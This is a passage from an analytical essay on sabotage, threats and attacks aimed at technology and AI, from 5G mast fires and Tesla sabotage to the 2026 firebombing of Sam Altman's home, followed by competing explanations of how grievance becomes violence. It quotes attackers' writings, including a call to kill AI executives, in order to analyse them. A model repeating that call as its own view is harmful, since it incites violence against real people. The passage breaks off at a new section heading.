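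At least some of these arsonists clearly acted on the rumor that 5G was dangerous. A court in Liverpool jailed a man for three years for burning a mast, and police found that he had been reading about the supposed danger of 5G. The arsonists had not lost work to 5G, and it had not made anyone ill. But to someone who believed the rumor, a nearby mast was an urgent threat to the neighborhood, and burning it could seem like self-defense. People can therefore attack a technology that has harmed no one, and their attacks are not evidence that it is dangerous. Most people who believed the rumor did not burn anything, so belief alone cannot explain who acted.

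Lubrano mentions attacks on 5G equipment in Britain, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands while discussing the far right. But many of the British arsonists do not seem to have belonged to the far right or to any kind of anti-technology extremism. They feared one type of network, and the rumor about it spread largely through people's phones.

Phone companies repaired the masts and kept building the 5G network, which most people in Britain now have. Much of the campaign against the network shifted to opposing lockdowns and vaccines.

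### A data center in Virginia and a car factory in Germany

In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia. He had tried to buy explosives from a man working undercover for the FBI. Pendley pleaded guilty, and a federal court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Pendley planned to attack a data center, the kind of building that opponents of AI now threaten, but his grievance was with the government. He believed that the data center served the FBI and the CIA, and he hoped that an attack would provoke a reaction from the "oligarchy" that would turn Americans against it. He also thought it could take down most of the internet. The plot did no damage, and northern Virginia has continued to add data centers. No anti-technology group was behind the plot.

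In March 2024 saboteurs cut off electricity to Tesla's factory in Grünheide, near Berlin, stopping production for several days and leaving nearby homes without power. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. An anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility. It has existed since 2011 and, by Lubrano's count, has carried out at least 13 attacks. Its complaints about Tesla included the exploitation of workers, damage to the environment and surveillance, so the attack was aimed at the company's conduct as well as at technology in general.

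The factory soon reopened. In a nonbinding vote a few weeks before the attack, most local residents who took part had opposed Tesla's plan to expand it. The council approved a smaller expansion that May. The lost production was expensive, but the sabotage had no clear effect on the council's decision, and the vote may have done more to reduce the expansion. The Vulkangruppe later claimed an attack on Berlin's power supply in January 2026.

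### Revolution by legal means

Some people accept much of Kaczynski's diagnosis without adopting his methods. Anti-Tech Resistance, founded in France in 2022, draws heavily on his books and wants to destroy the technological system and return to pre-industrial tools. It describes itself as an aboveground movement and mostly publishes articles, runs workshops and holds debates. In November 2024, its members blockaded a cybersecurity conference in Rennes over its support for military and civilian AI. Lowy Institute's *When technology becomes target political violence* reports that the group, which now calls itself Anti-Tech Revolution, seeks to dismantle the system by legal and nonviolent means. A blockade may not be legal, but it is closer to civil disobedience than to sabotage.

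The group's goal of collapse is harder to reconcile with nonviolence than its conduct is. Billions of people depend on industrial farming, clean water and modern medicine, and a sudden collapse would kill many of them however it came about. Kaczynski openly accepted this, and argued that the collapse should come soon because it would be worse the larger the system grew. The group can sincerely reject violence and still hope for an event worse than any bombing. The police, though, are concerned with the conduct of its members, who are not known to have injured anyone.

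## Attacks and threats over AI in 2025 and 2026

Since the start of 2025, attackers have set fire to a data center site near Paris, cut off electricity to parts of Berlin, shot at a city councilor's house in Indianapolis and thrown a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Most such attacks come from individuals or small cells who have converged on similar targets, and Lubrano thinks it would be misleading to call the attacks a coordinated international campaign.

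AI mattered more in some of these incidents than in others. Nearly all the evidence of motive consists of statements, such as a note at the scene, a claim of responsibility on a website, or writings that prosecutors attribute to the accused. The table below grades the evidence of an AI motive as strong if AI is the main reason given. The evidence is partial if AI or data centers are an important reason among others, or if the stated objection is to data centers with no mention of AI. It is weak if AI is marginal or only an outside observer has brought it up, and unknown if nobody has published a motive. The grades do not measure how serious an attack was or how likely an accused person is to be guilty.

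| Date | Target | Damage or outcome | Responsibility and legal status | Evidence of an AI motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Tesla dealerships, cars and chargers in Europe and the United States | Fires and vandalism in many cities | Anarchist call to action in Europe, criminal charges in the United States | Weak |
| May 2025 | Power supply around Cannes, France | About 160,000 homes affected | Anonymous claim | Weak |
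| September 2025 | Power supply of the Adlershof technology park, Berlin | Tens of thousands of households without power, some for days | Attributed to anarchists | Weak |
| November 2025 | Equinix construction site, Meudon, France | Fire | Claim by an anarchist cell | Partial |
| November 21, 2025 | OpenAI's offices, San Francisco | Lockdown, no attack | Alleged threat by a former activist | Strong, but for a threat only |
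| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power | Claim by the Vulkangruppe | Partial |
| April 6, 2026 | Home of councilor Ron Gibson, Indianapolis | 13 shots | No suspect named in June coverage | Partial |
| About April 7, 2026 | University site in Pisa, electrical facilities near Bourges | Incendiary attacks, power cut at arms factories | Claims by anarchist cells | Weak |
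| April 10, 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Fire on a gate | One man charged, pleaded not guilty to the state charges | Strong |
| June 2026 | Sports event at the White House | Plot foiled | Five people charged | Weak |
| June 21, 2026 | Substation in Mesa, Arizona | Nearly $148,000 | One man indicted, trial set for March 2027 | Unknown |

The table leaves out attacks by states, such as Iran's strikes on cloud facilities during the war of 2026.

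### Fires at Tesla dealerships

In spring 2025, a call to action titled "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla" circulated on anarchist blogs, and people attacked Tesla dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin, Dresden and other European cities. This was the biggest wave of attacks on a technology company in this period, but it had little to do with AI. According to Lubrano, the anarchists saw Tesla as a symbol of surveillance and of environmental harm presented as green innovation.

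Many other people were angry at Tesla that spring because its chief executive, Elon Musk, was working for the Trump administration. The Tesla Takedown movement protested outside showrooms during the same period that the anarchists were attacking showrooms at night. If a car burned and nobody left a note, the cause could have been the anarchists' grievances, anger at Musk's government role, or something else.

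In the United States, the FBI warned in March 2025 that it knew of incidents targeting Teslas in at least nine states since January. That month, the Justice Department announced charges against three people accused of firebombing Tesla cars or charging stations. Slogans at some of the sites were aimed at Elon Musk or President Trump, not AI.

Most of the anger behind the 2025 fires at Tesla dealerships was about Elon Musk's politics. Because Tesla develops AI for self-driving cars and humanoid robots, a researcher could count every fire as an attack on an AI company, but that would wrongly make 2025 look like the start of a large anti-AI campaign.

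### Sabotage in France, Germany and Italy

In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to a construction site in Meudon, just outside Paris, where the American data center operator Equinix was building an "Artificial Intelligence Campus" with the power and cooling that AI training needs. The cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. According to Lubrano, it claimed that Equinix works with the military contractors behind AI for border control and for weapons used in Gaza.

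Of the European attacks, the Meudon fire has the clearest connection to AI. The attackers chose a building intended for AI and objected to how armies and border police use AI, so they might not have targeted a data center for medical research unless they also shared the broader objection to technology that is common among insurrectionary anarchists.

The power cut in Berlin did far more harm to the public, cutting off electricity to 45,000 homes in the middle of winter. The Vulkangruppe, the anarchist network that had sabotaged Tesla's German factory in 2024, claimed the attack. In Lubrano's paraphrase, the group wanted to disrupt both the fossil fuel industry and AI's "power-thirsty data centres" to protect the Earth and those who live on it. Hardly any of the people who lost power at home can have had a say over either industry.

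The attacks in Pisa and near Bourges are harder to connect with AI. The targets were the construction site of a new technology center at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, and, near Bourges in central France, a group of electrical facilities that supply arms factories. The anarchist cells that claimed the attacks denounced the ties between technology, research and war. They may well have had AI in mind, since armies now use it to select targets, but Lubrano does not mention AI when summarizing their claims.

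Observers who expect an AI motive can find one in many acts of sabotage. The people who damaged French railways at the opening of the 2024 Olympics complained that the Games were a testing ground for mass policing, and Lubrano suggests that this concern was "potentially linked" to AI surveillance. A similar complaint followed sabotage of train lines during the 2026 Winter Games in Italy. The statement about the Cannes power cut during the film festival mentioned important "technological factories" in the area. These statements don't establish an AI motive, because someone who hates police surveillance may object just as strongly to ordinary cameras, and a technology factory can make many things besides AI.

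Lubrano mentions no arrests for the attacks in Meudon, Berlin, Pisa or Bourges. Without a suspect, investigators cannot compare a claim of responsibility with what its writer told friends or searched for online beforehand. Cells that want to inspire others have some incentive to explain their motives accurately, but they also choose explanations that will appeal to sympathizers. Groups sometimes claim attacks they did not commit, as Individualists Tending Towards the Wild did.

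On April 3, 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Theodore Kaczynski. The suspect ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled, which had more than 200,000 followers, and allegedly used it to encourage attacks on major institutions and share instructions for making weapons. Lubrano describes the suspect's beliefs as anarcho-primitivism, the rejection of civilization in favor of a return to life before industry. AI would be one target among many for someone with those beliefs. The follower count is a poor measure of support for violence, since people may follow an account with that name out of an interest in nature.

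### Shots at a councilor's home

Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, woke early on April 6, 2026, to find that someone had fired 13 rounds into his home. A note under his doormat read, "No Data Centers." Gibson had voted for a data center in his district, according to *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a June Newsweek story that the Miami Herald carried. The story names no suspect.

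The three-word note makes opposition to the data center by far the most likely motive, but it doesn't include the writer's reason for opposing it. The reason may have been one of the usual local complaints about bills, water or noise, or a belief that AI would destroy humanity.

The shooting resembles terrorism more than most sabotage does. Someone fired into a house where a person was sleeping, apparently because of how that person had voted. If the shooter meant to frighten officials into rejecting data centers, the attack would come close to the federal definition of domestic terrorism. A court would need evidence of that intent beyond the note.

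### The lockdown at OpenAI

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices. Wired reported that the company had information that a man previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group, wanted to hurt its staff. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI that is smarter than people, and its members had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in protests.

Stop AI had itself warned the police and AI companies' security teams about the man because, it said, he had attacked another member in a dispute over money and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. No attack took place at the offices that day.

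The man almost certainly opposed AI, since he had campaigned against it, but what he intended to do is much less certain. OpenAI took the warning seriously enough to lock down, though companies have good reason to do that even when an attack is unlikely. The case also shows that activist groups, which people sometimes treat mainly as a source of danger, can be the first to notice that a member has become dangerous.

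### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and started a fire on top of the driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, later that morning at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Prosecutors allege that he struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

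The evidence of an AI motive is stronger here than in any other completed attack on the list. Police allegedly found Moreno-Gama carrying a document under his own name, entitled "Your Last Warning". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), it contained arguments against AI, a call to kill AI executives and investors, a list of names and addresses, and an admission that he had tried to kill Altman. He allegedly emailed a version to his former college in Texas the same day. The Miami Herald reports that other writings investigators attribute to him warned of "our impending extinction".

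The document ended with a letter to Altman, which said that if he survived, he should take this as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself." Elsewhere, according to an Associated Press report carried by WBOC, Moreno-Gama allegedly explained that he was acting in person because he was going to tell others to kill: "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere." This reasoning closely matches the idea of propaganda of the deed.

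Moreno-Gama had peacefully discussed AI risk before the attack. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that he joined a group that wants to pause AI development until it can be made safe, and often posted on its Discord server. His online activity suggests that his interest in AI safety turned into fear of extinction and finally into praise of martyrdom. In a podcast interview some months before the attack, he reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione (Lubrano, *A Silent Escalation*, 2026).

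The group and many other organizations critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Membership in a public chat server is a loose connection, since anyone can join and the other members may never have heard about a plan for violence.

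**Mental health and the court case**

Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty on May 5, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Federal prosecutors charged him separately with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The U.S. attorney said prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials.

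The defense describes him as a young man in a mental health crisis. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters he has a history of autism and mental illness, and accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" to gain the support of a billionaire (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). At a bail hearing, Ward said the defendant had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and received more than one diagnosis. He had worked at a pizzeria and attended community college, and he had no criminal record.

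Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan answered that Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks, and said he had rented a car, acquired a gun and ammunition, and driven from Texas to find Altman. She also complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. Ward replied that the defense had supplied everything it meant to use at the hearing. The judge, Kenneth Wine, said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

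At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In California, diversion allows a judge to suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, and to dismiss the charges if the treatment succeeds. The defense said it was not requesting diversion for now, but that he had been in acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

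Mental illness and opposition to AI can both be part of the explanation. A person in psychosis can still choose a target because of beliefs about AI and plan a long journey to reach it. But if the defense is right, the case is weaker evidence of how people who fear extinction from AI usually behave. A court may also have to decide whether the defendant was capable of forming the intent to kill that the most serious charges require.

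Some people cheered the attack online. One wrote that it "should be a nightly occurrence", according to Lubrano. The Soufan Center found a "limited but notable" number of supportive messages, far fewer than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. Posting approval takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that the writer would carry out an attack, but it may encourage someone already considering one.

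### An explosion in Arizona and a plot in Washington

On June 21, 2026, an explosion and fire damaged an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center. A grand jury has indicted a 23-year-old man on five felony charges, including arson, burglary and misconduct involving weapons. According to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (2026), authorities allege that he entered the fenced site illegally with an explosive device. He suffered burns and called 911. He is in jail with bond set at $1 million, and his trial is set for March 10, 2027.

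The report of the indictment gives no motive for the substation explosion. Evidence at the trial may establish one, but until then the case does not belong in a count of attacks motivated by AI. Hostility to the data center that buys the electricity is an obvious possible motive, especially after the April attacks. But people damaged substations long before the AI boom, for reasons that ranged from stealing metal to wanting to start a race war.

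There is evidence that the alleged plot against a mixed martial arts event at the White House involved a grievance about data centers, but it was only one of several. Police began investigating on June 10, 2026, when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect reported that her son had stockpiled weapons and joined an online group. According to prosecutors, the group complained about "data centers taking up all the water in communities", corrupt government and officials' handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files. U.S. support for Israel was another grievance. The plotters allegedly meant to attack the crowd on June 14. Authorities arrested five people and charged them with conspiracy to commit murder. The Secret Service said the event was never at risk, the Miami Herald reports.

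The target had nothing to do with AI, and the complaint about data centers concerned water. The plot suggests that data centers have become one of the grievances that angry people pick up online, which is different from a movement against AI. A racist attack on a mosque in San Diego may be a similar case. According to AlterNet's summary of a report in *The Guardian*, the two attackers, who called themselves ecofascists, mentioned "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated content) among their motives. They attacked Muslims, not a technology company, so AI can hardly have been the main reason.

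### Threats against local officials

Local officials receive some of the most threatening messages about AI. The Soufan Center found that most violent posts about data centers threatened the buildings, but that opponents often aimed abusive campaigns at the officials who decide on the projects. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) also describes officials around the country facing threats as opposition grows.

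Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned at a board meeting in May 2026. "I can't take it anymore. The threats," she said. The sender of one message hoped the board members would die of Lyme disease. The township is the site of a 1.4-gigawatt data center project, part of the Stargate program of OpenAI and the software company Oracle.

The board had at first sided with residents and voted against rezoning farmland for the project. After the dispute ended in a settlement and construction went ahead, angry residents started efforts to recall officials. Officials in a small township may have little power to stop a project backed by companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but they are much easier to find than the companies' executives.

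Wishing that someone would die of a disease is vicious but not clearly a threat, because the writer does not promise to do anything. A count of threats that included such messages would be much higher than one limited to statements a prosecutor could use. Either kind of message can drive someone out of a part-time public job, so resignations may be a better measure of the harm than criminal cases, provided that officials give their reasons, as Zink did.

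### What can be counted

There is no reliable count of attacks over AI, and one is hard to produce because no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence exists. Lubrano notes that researchers have often classed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. One database could list the Berlin power cut as left-wing terrorism and another as environmental sabotage, and a search of either for "AI" might miss it.

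Lubrano cites figures from Europol, the European Union's police agency, showing that left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Some of these attacks targeted technology, but the percentages do not show how many. The percentages can also rise merely because other kinds of terrorism decline.

For The Soufan Center's surveys, researchers read internet posts themselves and used software to collect anti-AI content from social media. They found that the most common threats were to sabotage planned or working data centers, and that a small but growing number of comments were violent. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* reports hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of the discussion.

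One person may write dozens of posts, and most people who threaten a building online never go near it, so hundreds of posts do not mean hundreds of potential attackers. The number of posts should also rise as more towns argue about data centers, even if the share of violent comments stays the same. To show that opponents were becoming more violent, researchers would need to publish threats as a share of all comments, collected the same way each year. Because they searched for hostile content, even that figure would describe critics of AI and not the general public.

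In a count of political violence in general, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism, identified 74 violent attacks and disrupted plots in the United States in 2025 (*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recorded 40 terrorist attacks and 31 deaths that year, according to WaterISAC's *Center for Strategic and International Studies*, a security bulletin for water utilities. The totals differ partly because ISD counts disrupted plots as well as attacks. If the total for 2026 matched ISD's for 2025, the attacks on the homes of Gibson and Altman would make up less than 3% of it.

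The Gibson case is hard to classify because the note on the doormat fits two different motives. ISD puts an incident in a separate "grievance-based" class if the attacker wanted revenge on particular people and did not seek social or political change. Seven of the 74 incidents in 2025 fell into that class. The shooting at Gibson's house would belong there if the attacker wanted to punish him for a vote, but it would count as political if the attacker wanted to scare the whole council away from data centers.

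Researchers also have to decide what counts as one incident. Whether they count the Tesla fires as a single campaign or as dozens of separate crimes could alone determine whether 2025 or 2026 looks worse. Publicity also affects which incidents get reported. After the firebomb at Altman's house, journalists had a reason to report a burned cable or a threatening letter as part of a trend, when they might have ignored the same event a year earlier. Small attacks that nobody claims probably still go unrecorded.

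CSIS has begun to study the subject separately. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines the record of anti-AI violence and how earlier terrorist causes emerged. The public record so far is better suited to listing a few cases than to estimating a rate or trend. Two attacks on homes within five days in April 2026 were alarming, but the Counter Extremism Project notes that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

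## Explanations of how hostility becomes violence

Tens of millions of Americans think AI is bad for society, and very few of them have attacked anything because of it. A good explanation has to account for those few without implying that millions of others would have done the same.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, proposed one of the most detailed explanations in April 2026. Research on AI and terrorism had mostly asked how terrorists might use AI. Veilleux-Lepage asked whether AI creates the conditions in which people turn to violence, including people outside the extremist milieus that Lubrano describes. The argument has five premises:

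1. AI harms people, or seems to, in their economic, political and personal lives.
2. Often nobody can say which person is responsible for the harm.
3. AI spreads faster than courts, legislatures and welfare systems can adapt.
4. People therefore come to believe that lawful ways of getting redress are closed.
5. Some of them blame the people and buildings they can see, and a few attack.

### Three domains of grievance

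Grievances about the economic order concern who gains from AI and who loses. Job losses may now reach office workers with degrees, who could lose social standing as well as income. Veilleux-Lepage cites Noam Gidron and Peter Hall's finding that a sense of falling status predicts support for the radical right better than material position does. The profits go to a few companies, while people living near data centers face higher electricity bills and strained water supplies.

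In the domain of state and institutional power, people believe that governments are failing to control AI or are using it against them. OpenAI, for example, joined a lobbying campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Israeli military reportedly used a system called Lavender to mark about 37,000 Palestinians as targets, with officers taking about 20 seconds to approve each one. The military denies having a kill list. Veilleux-Lepage also places fear of human extinction in this domain, because people who hold it often think governments are too slow to prevent it.

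The third domain is social and personal life. Recommendation algorithms may weaken the family and community ties that protect people from extremist recruiters. AI can also harm people directly. In 2024 a 14-year-old killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot. Veilleux-Lepage suggests that relatives of such victims might turn to violence, though this boy's mother sued the company instead.

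Observers expected job loss to cause violence more than any of these other grievances. In a September 2025 forecast, the risk intelligence company RANE called it the most predictable way for AI to stoke anger. But nobody has given the loss of a job to AI as a motive for any of the main attacks of 2025 and 2026. This may be because mass layoffs have not happened yet. Veilleux-Lepage treats the fire at the Kimberly-Clark warehouse in California as a template for what displaced workers might do, but concedes that the accused man did not mention AI. The fire was apparently about pay, and workers burned their employers' property long before AI existed, so it is weak support for a theory about AI.

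### The accountability gap

An accountability gap occurs when someone is harmed through an AI system and no particular person can be held responsible. Suppose a welfare agency buys software to check claims, and the software mistakes a claimant's one-time payment for a monthly salary and marks her as too well off for benefits. The programmers wrote the rule years earlier, and it works for most people. The manager who bought the software has never heard of her. The caseworker who signed the refusal saw only a score and had a few minutes for each file. The claimant has lost her income and cannot find anyone who made that decision.

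The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. If the agency fires the caseworker for signing the refusal, the caseworker has become a moral crumple zone. This differs from an accountability gap because the wrong person is blamed, rather than nobody. One mistake can lead to both, since an inquiry might clear the caseworker and leave the claimant with no one to blame.

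The two concepts suggest different targets for anger. A claimant who accepts the agency's story may hate the caseworker, while one who doesn't may look for someone or something else that represents the system, such as the head of the software company or the agency's office.

Veilleux-Lepage probably goes too far in arguing that the accountability gap distinguishes grievances about AI from those about earlier technologies. Any large organization, such as an insurer, can spread a decision across so many rules and departments that nobody seems to have made it. AI may make such cases more common and harder to untangle. An organization can also be legally liable when none of its employees is personally to blame, so the claimant could still appeal or sue.

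The accountability gap also fits poorly with the two American attacks most clearly connected with AI or data centers. Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councilor, had publicly supported a data center, so it was clear who had made that choice. Sam Altman is the well-known head of OpenAI, and the writings that investigators attribute to his alleged attacker concern extinction, a feared catastrophe rather than an injury already suffered. Veilleux-Lepage recognizes that the two work differently. Gibson may have been a stand-in for a distant company, but the three-word note at his door is not enough to show that.

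People may blame data centers simply because they give a hard-to-locate system what the Counter Extremism Project calls "a physical address". Someone who is angry about AI in general can drive to a data center, and a town may have only one. Veilleux-Lepage also expects target substitution, in which attackers turn from well-protected targets to easier ones.

### When redress seems closed

Veilleux-Lepage calls the mismatch between fast technology and slow institutions the "tempo problem". ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its release in November 2022, but courts can take decades to deal with a new kind of harm. No American jury found social media companies liable for harm caused by the design of their platforms until March 2026, when one awarded $6 million to a plaintiff who had started using Instagram at age six.

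This premise requires only that people believe they have no means of redress, and AI companies may encourage that belief. The National (2026) reported a panelist's warning that business leaders who present AI as inevitable can create desperation among people vulnerable to extremism. Gliha and Freeman describe arrests of residents at public meetings about data centers. Such arrests could have a similar effect on people who thought the meeting was their chance to object.

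The best historical evidence that a government's response can push opponents toward violence comes from Dieter Rucht's comparison of movements against nuclear power. Governments that negotiated early avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed opponents faced more radical movements. In 1977 French police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 at the site of the Superphénix reactor in Creys-Malville, and some of the movement's members turned to sabotage. The comparison cannot fully separate cause from effect, though, because governments may be quicker to use force against movements that are already becoming radical.

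Lawful resistance to American data centers has often been effective. The research firm Data Center Watch counted $98 billion worth of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. By the end of that year, hundreds of local groups were active in 42 states, according to figures cited by The Soufan Center (2026). It also describes a contagion effect, in which complaints from towns that have data centers prompt other towns to resist before construction starts. The most widespread opposition has therefore been lawful. This suggests that the premise about closed redress applies better to particular disputes than to data centers as a whole, since people who lose a local vote may still think the process was rigged.

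### What the theory leaves open

Veilleux-Lepage concedes that the theory is untested against representative data and does not predict how often or when violence will occur. Its cases come mostly from North America and Western Europe, so it may not apply to China, India or the Gulf states. The theory also holds that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. If it were sufficient, hundreds of millions of people would be potential attackers.

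The theory that people attack AI only if they feel harmed and believe they have no lawful redress is hard to refute in practice. An attacker who lacked either belief would disprove it, but an investigator could attribute both to almost anyone who breaks the law over AI. The harm can be imaginary, as it was when people burned 5G masts, and redress only has to seem unavailable. The theory also covers a very broad range of targets, from chief executives and university researchers to local officials and data center suppliers. Because few attacks would contradict it, the theory is more useful as a guide to where grievances may build up than as an explanation of a particular crime.

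### Rival explanations

Other explanations give AI a smaller role. They make different predictions about who attacks, whom or what they target, and when.

| Explanation | Who attacks | Target | When | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances created by AI | People who feel harmed or endangered by AI, often without a group | People and buildings that represent AI | As harm grows and redress seems closed | Partly fits the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes |
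| General rise in political violence | The kinds of people who attack other targets | Many targets, few connected with AI | When other political violence rises | Fits the White House plot |
| Imitation | Admirers of an earlier attacker | Mostly executives | After a publicized attack or trial | Partly fits the Altman attack, but not the sabotage in Europe |
| Mental illness | Individuals in crisis | Whatever their fears concern | During the crisis | May fit the Altman attack, but not sabotage by cells |
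| Older extremists add AI | Existing cells and their sympathizers | Mostly property, along with their older targets | Before and after the AI boom | Fits Meudon and Berlin, but not the American attacks on homes |

No single explanation fits all the cases. The European sabotage looks like the work of existing anarchist networks, while the American attacks on homes seem to have come from people angry or frightened about a particular project or about AI itself.

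**A general rise in violence**

ISD counted 74 violent incidents in the United States in 2025, including 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots. The total was 27% higher than in 2024, according to WaterISAC's summary. The incidents killed 50 people, about four times as many as the year before, though one or two very deadly attacks can account for most of such an increase.

ISD could connect only 35 of the 74 incidents with an extremist ideology or a subculture of nihilistic violence, whose members tend to value violence for its own sake. These subcultures accounted for 16 incidents, more than any other identified type. In about half of the incidents, the motive was unknown or unclear. If many attackers have no firm ideology, some will probably adopt whatever grievance is popular online, and AI is now one of the most popular. The alleged White House plotters, whose grievances included data centers,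 the Epstein files and support for Israel, seem to fit this description.

Longer trends are harder to establish. McCabe (2025), in *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, found that left-wing violence had risen over a decade from very low levels but remained well below historic levels of right-wing and jihadist violence. A month later, Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, accused a recent report of "fatal analytic flaws". A general rise in political violence could explain why there is more violence now, but not why someone would target an AI company rather than a bank.

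**The UnitedHealthcare killing**

In December 2024 a gunman in New York killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione and attribute to him a manifesto that blamed the health care industry for large-scale harm, not for a purely personal injury. Supporters raised money for his defense, sold merchandise with his picture and treated him as a folk hero. In the Emerson College poll, conducted about a week after the killing, many young voters excused it, though that early reaction may since have faded. The political scientist Robert Pape said the case showed how "the norms of violence are spreading into the commercial sector."

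The evidence of imitation is mostly statements attributed to the suspects. Altman's alleged attacker reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives, and the man accused of the California warehouse fire allegedly compared himself to Mangione. Thompson's killing may have given both men a model, and the reaction to it may have led them to expect admirers. It is less clear whether either man would have acted without that example. Imitation also does not explain the choice of AI as a target, since Mangione's alleged grievance was about health care.

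The timing of the attacks offers little evidence of imitation. Sixteen months passed between Thompson's killing and the firebomb at Altman's house. The shooting at Gibson's home came four days before the firebomb, but prosecutors say the man accused of the firebombing had been planning for weeks. If so, the shooting cannot have given him the idea. Two days after the firebomb, San Francisco police arrested two people over a shot allegedly fired toward Altman's property. That could have been imitation, but the arrests were for suspected negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly.

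**Mental illness**

A mental health crisis may explain why someone who had held the same opinion for years acted when they did. The defense in the Altman case says the accused was in acute psychosis. But most people with psychosis never attack anyone, and mental illness, like grievance, is far more common than the violence it is supposed to explain.

Illness also explains little about attacks by groups. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which protesters graffitied "burn the data centers". Shared belief and mutual encouragement are more likely explanations when several people act together.

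AI might contribute to violence by worsening a person's mental illness, whatever that person thinks of AI. *The New York Times* interviewed over 100 mental health professionals and learned of more than 30 crises linked to chatbots, some of them psychotic episodes. One California psychiatrist had evaluated two people in violent felony cases in which a chatbot had reinforced delusions before the crime. The victims of such violence may have no connection to AI, so a list of attacks on AI would not include it.

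**Older extremists with a new target**

According to GNET, the attack on Altman's home was another step in a "quiet escalation" of anti-technology violence over recent years. This is most convincing in Europe, where the Vulkangruppe had carried out sabotage for more than a decade before it mentioned AI's data centers in claiming responsibility for the Berlin power cut. Some evidence also comes from the United States. SOFX, summarizing documents that *Wired* obtained, reports that an intelligence center in Northern Virginia warned that anti-government extremists had prepared to attack data centers. But their aim was to disrupt the government, as Seth Pendley's had been in 2021, and such people might choose data centers even if AI did not exist.

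In an October 2026 analysis, McCabe examined new terrorist causes, which can grow out of old ones. Members of the Earth Liberation Front, for example, first targeted logging and similar industries and later destroyed genetically modified crops at university farms. The network gained a new cause without a new kind of recruit because its members already believed that industry was destroying nature.

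The alleged attacker in the Altman case, by contrast, reportedly came to violence through fear of AI itself, after joining a group that campaigns peacefully for a pause. Veilleux-Lepage argues that such a person does not have to distort what AI safety researchers say. Many of them already warn of catastrophe and name the companies responsible, and some say that governments have failed. The attacker adds the beliefs that lawful methods are useless and that he must therefore act himself. These are large additions, and nearly everyone who accepts the warnings rejects them.

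RANE predicted that cells would concentrate on property and that lone attackers would have fewer inhibitions about hurting people, which broadly matches the anarchist sabotage in Europe and the attack on Altman's home. It also called an assassination attempt over AI "only a matter of time", but that prediction had no deadline and so could hardly be proved wrong. RANE expected AI both to strengthen old ideologies and to create new ones, so its success in predicting targets does not favor either explanation.

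### Why so few people attack

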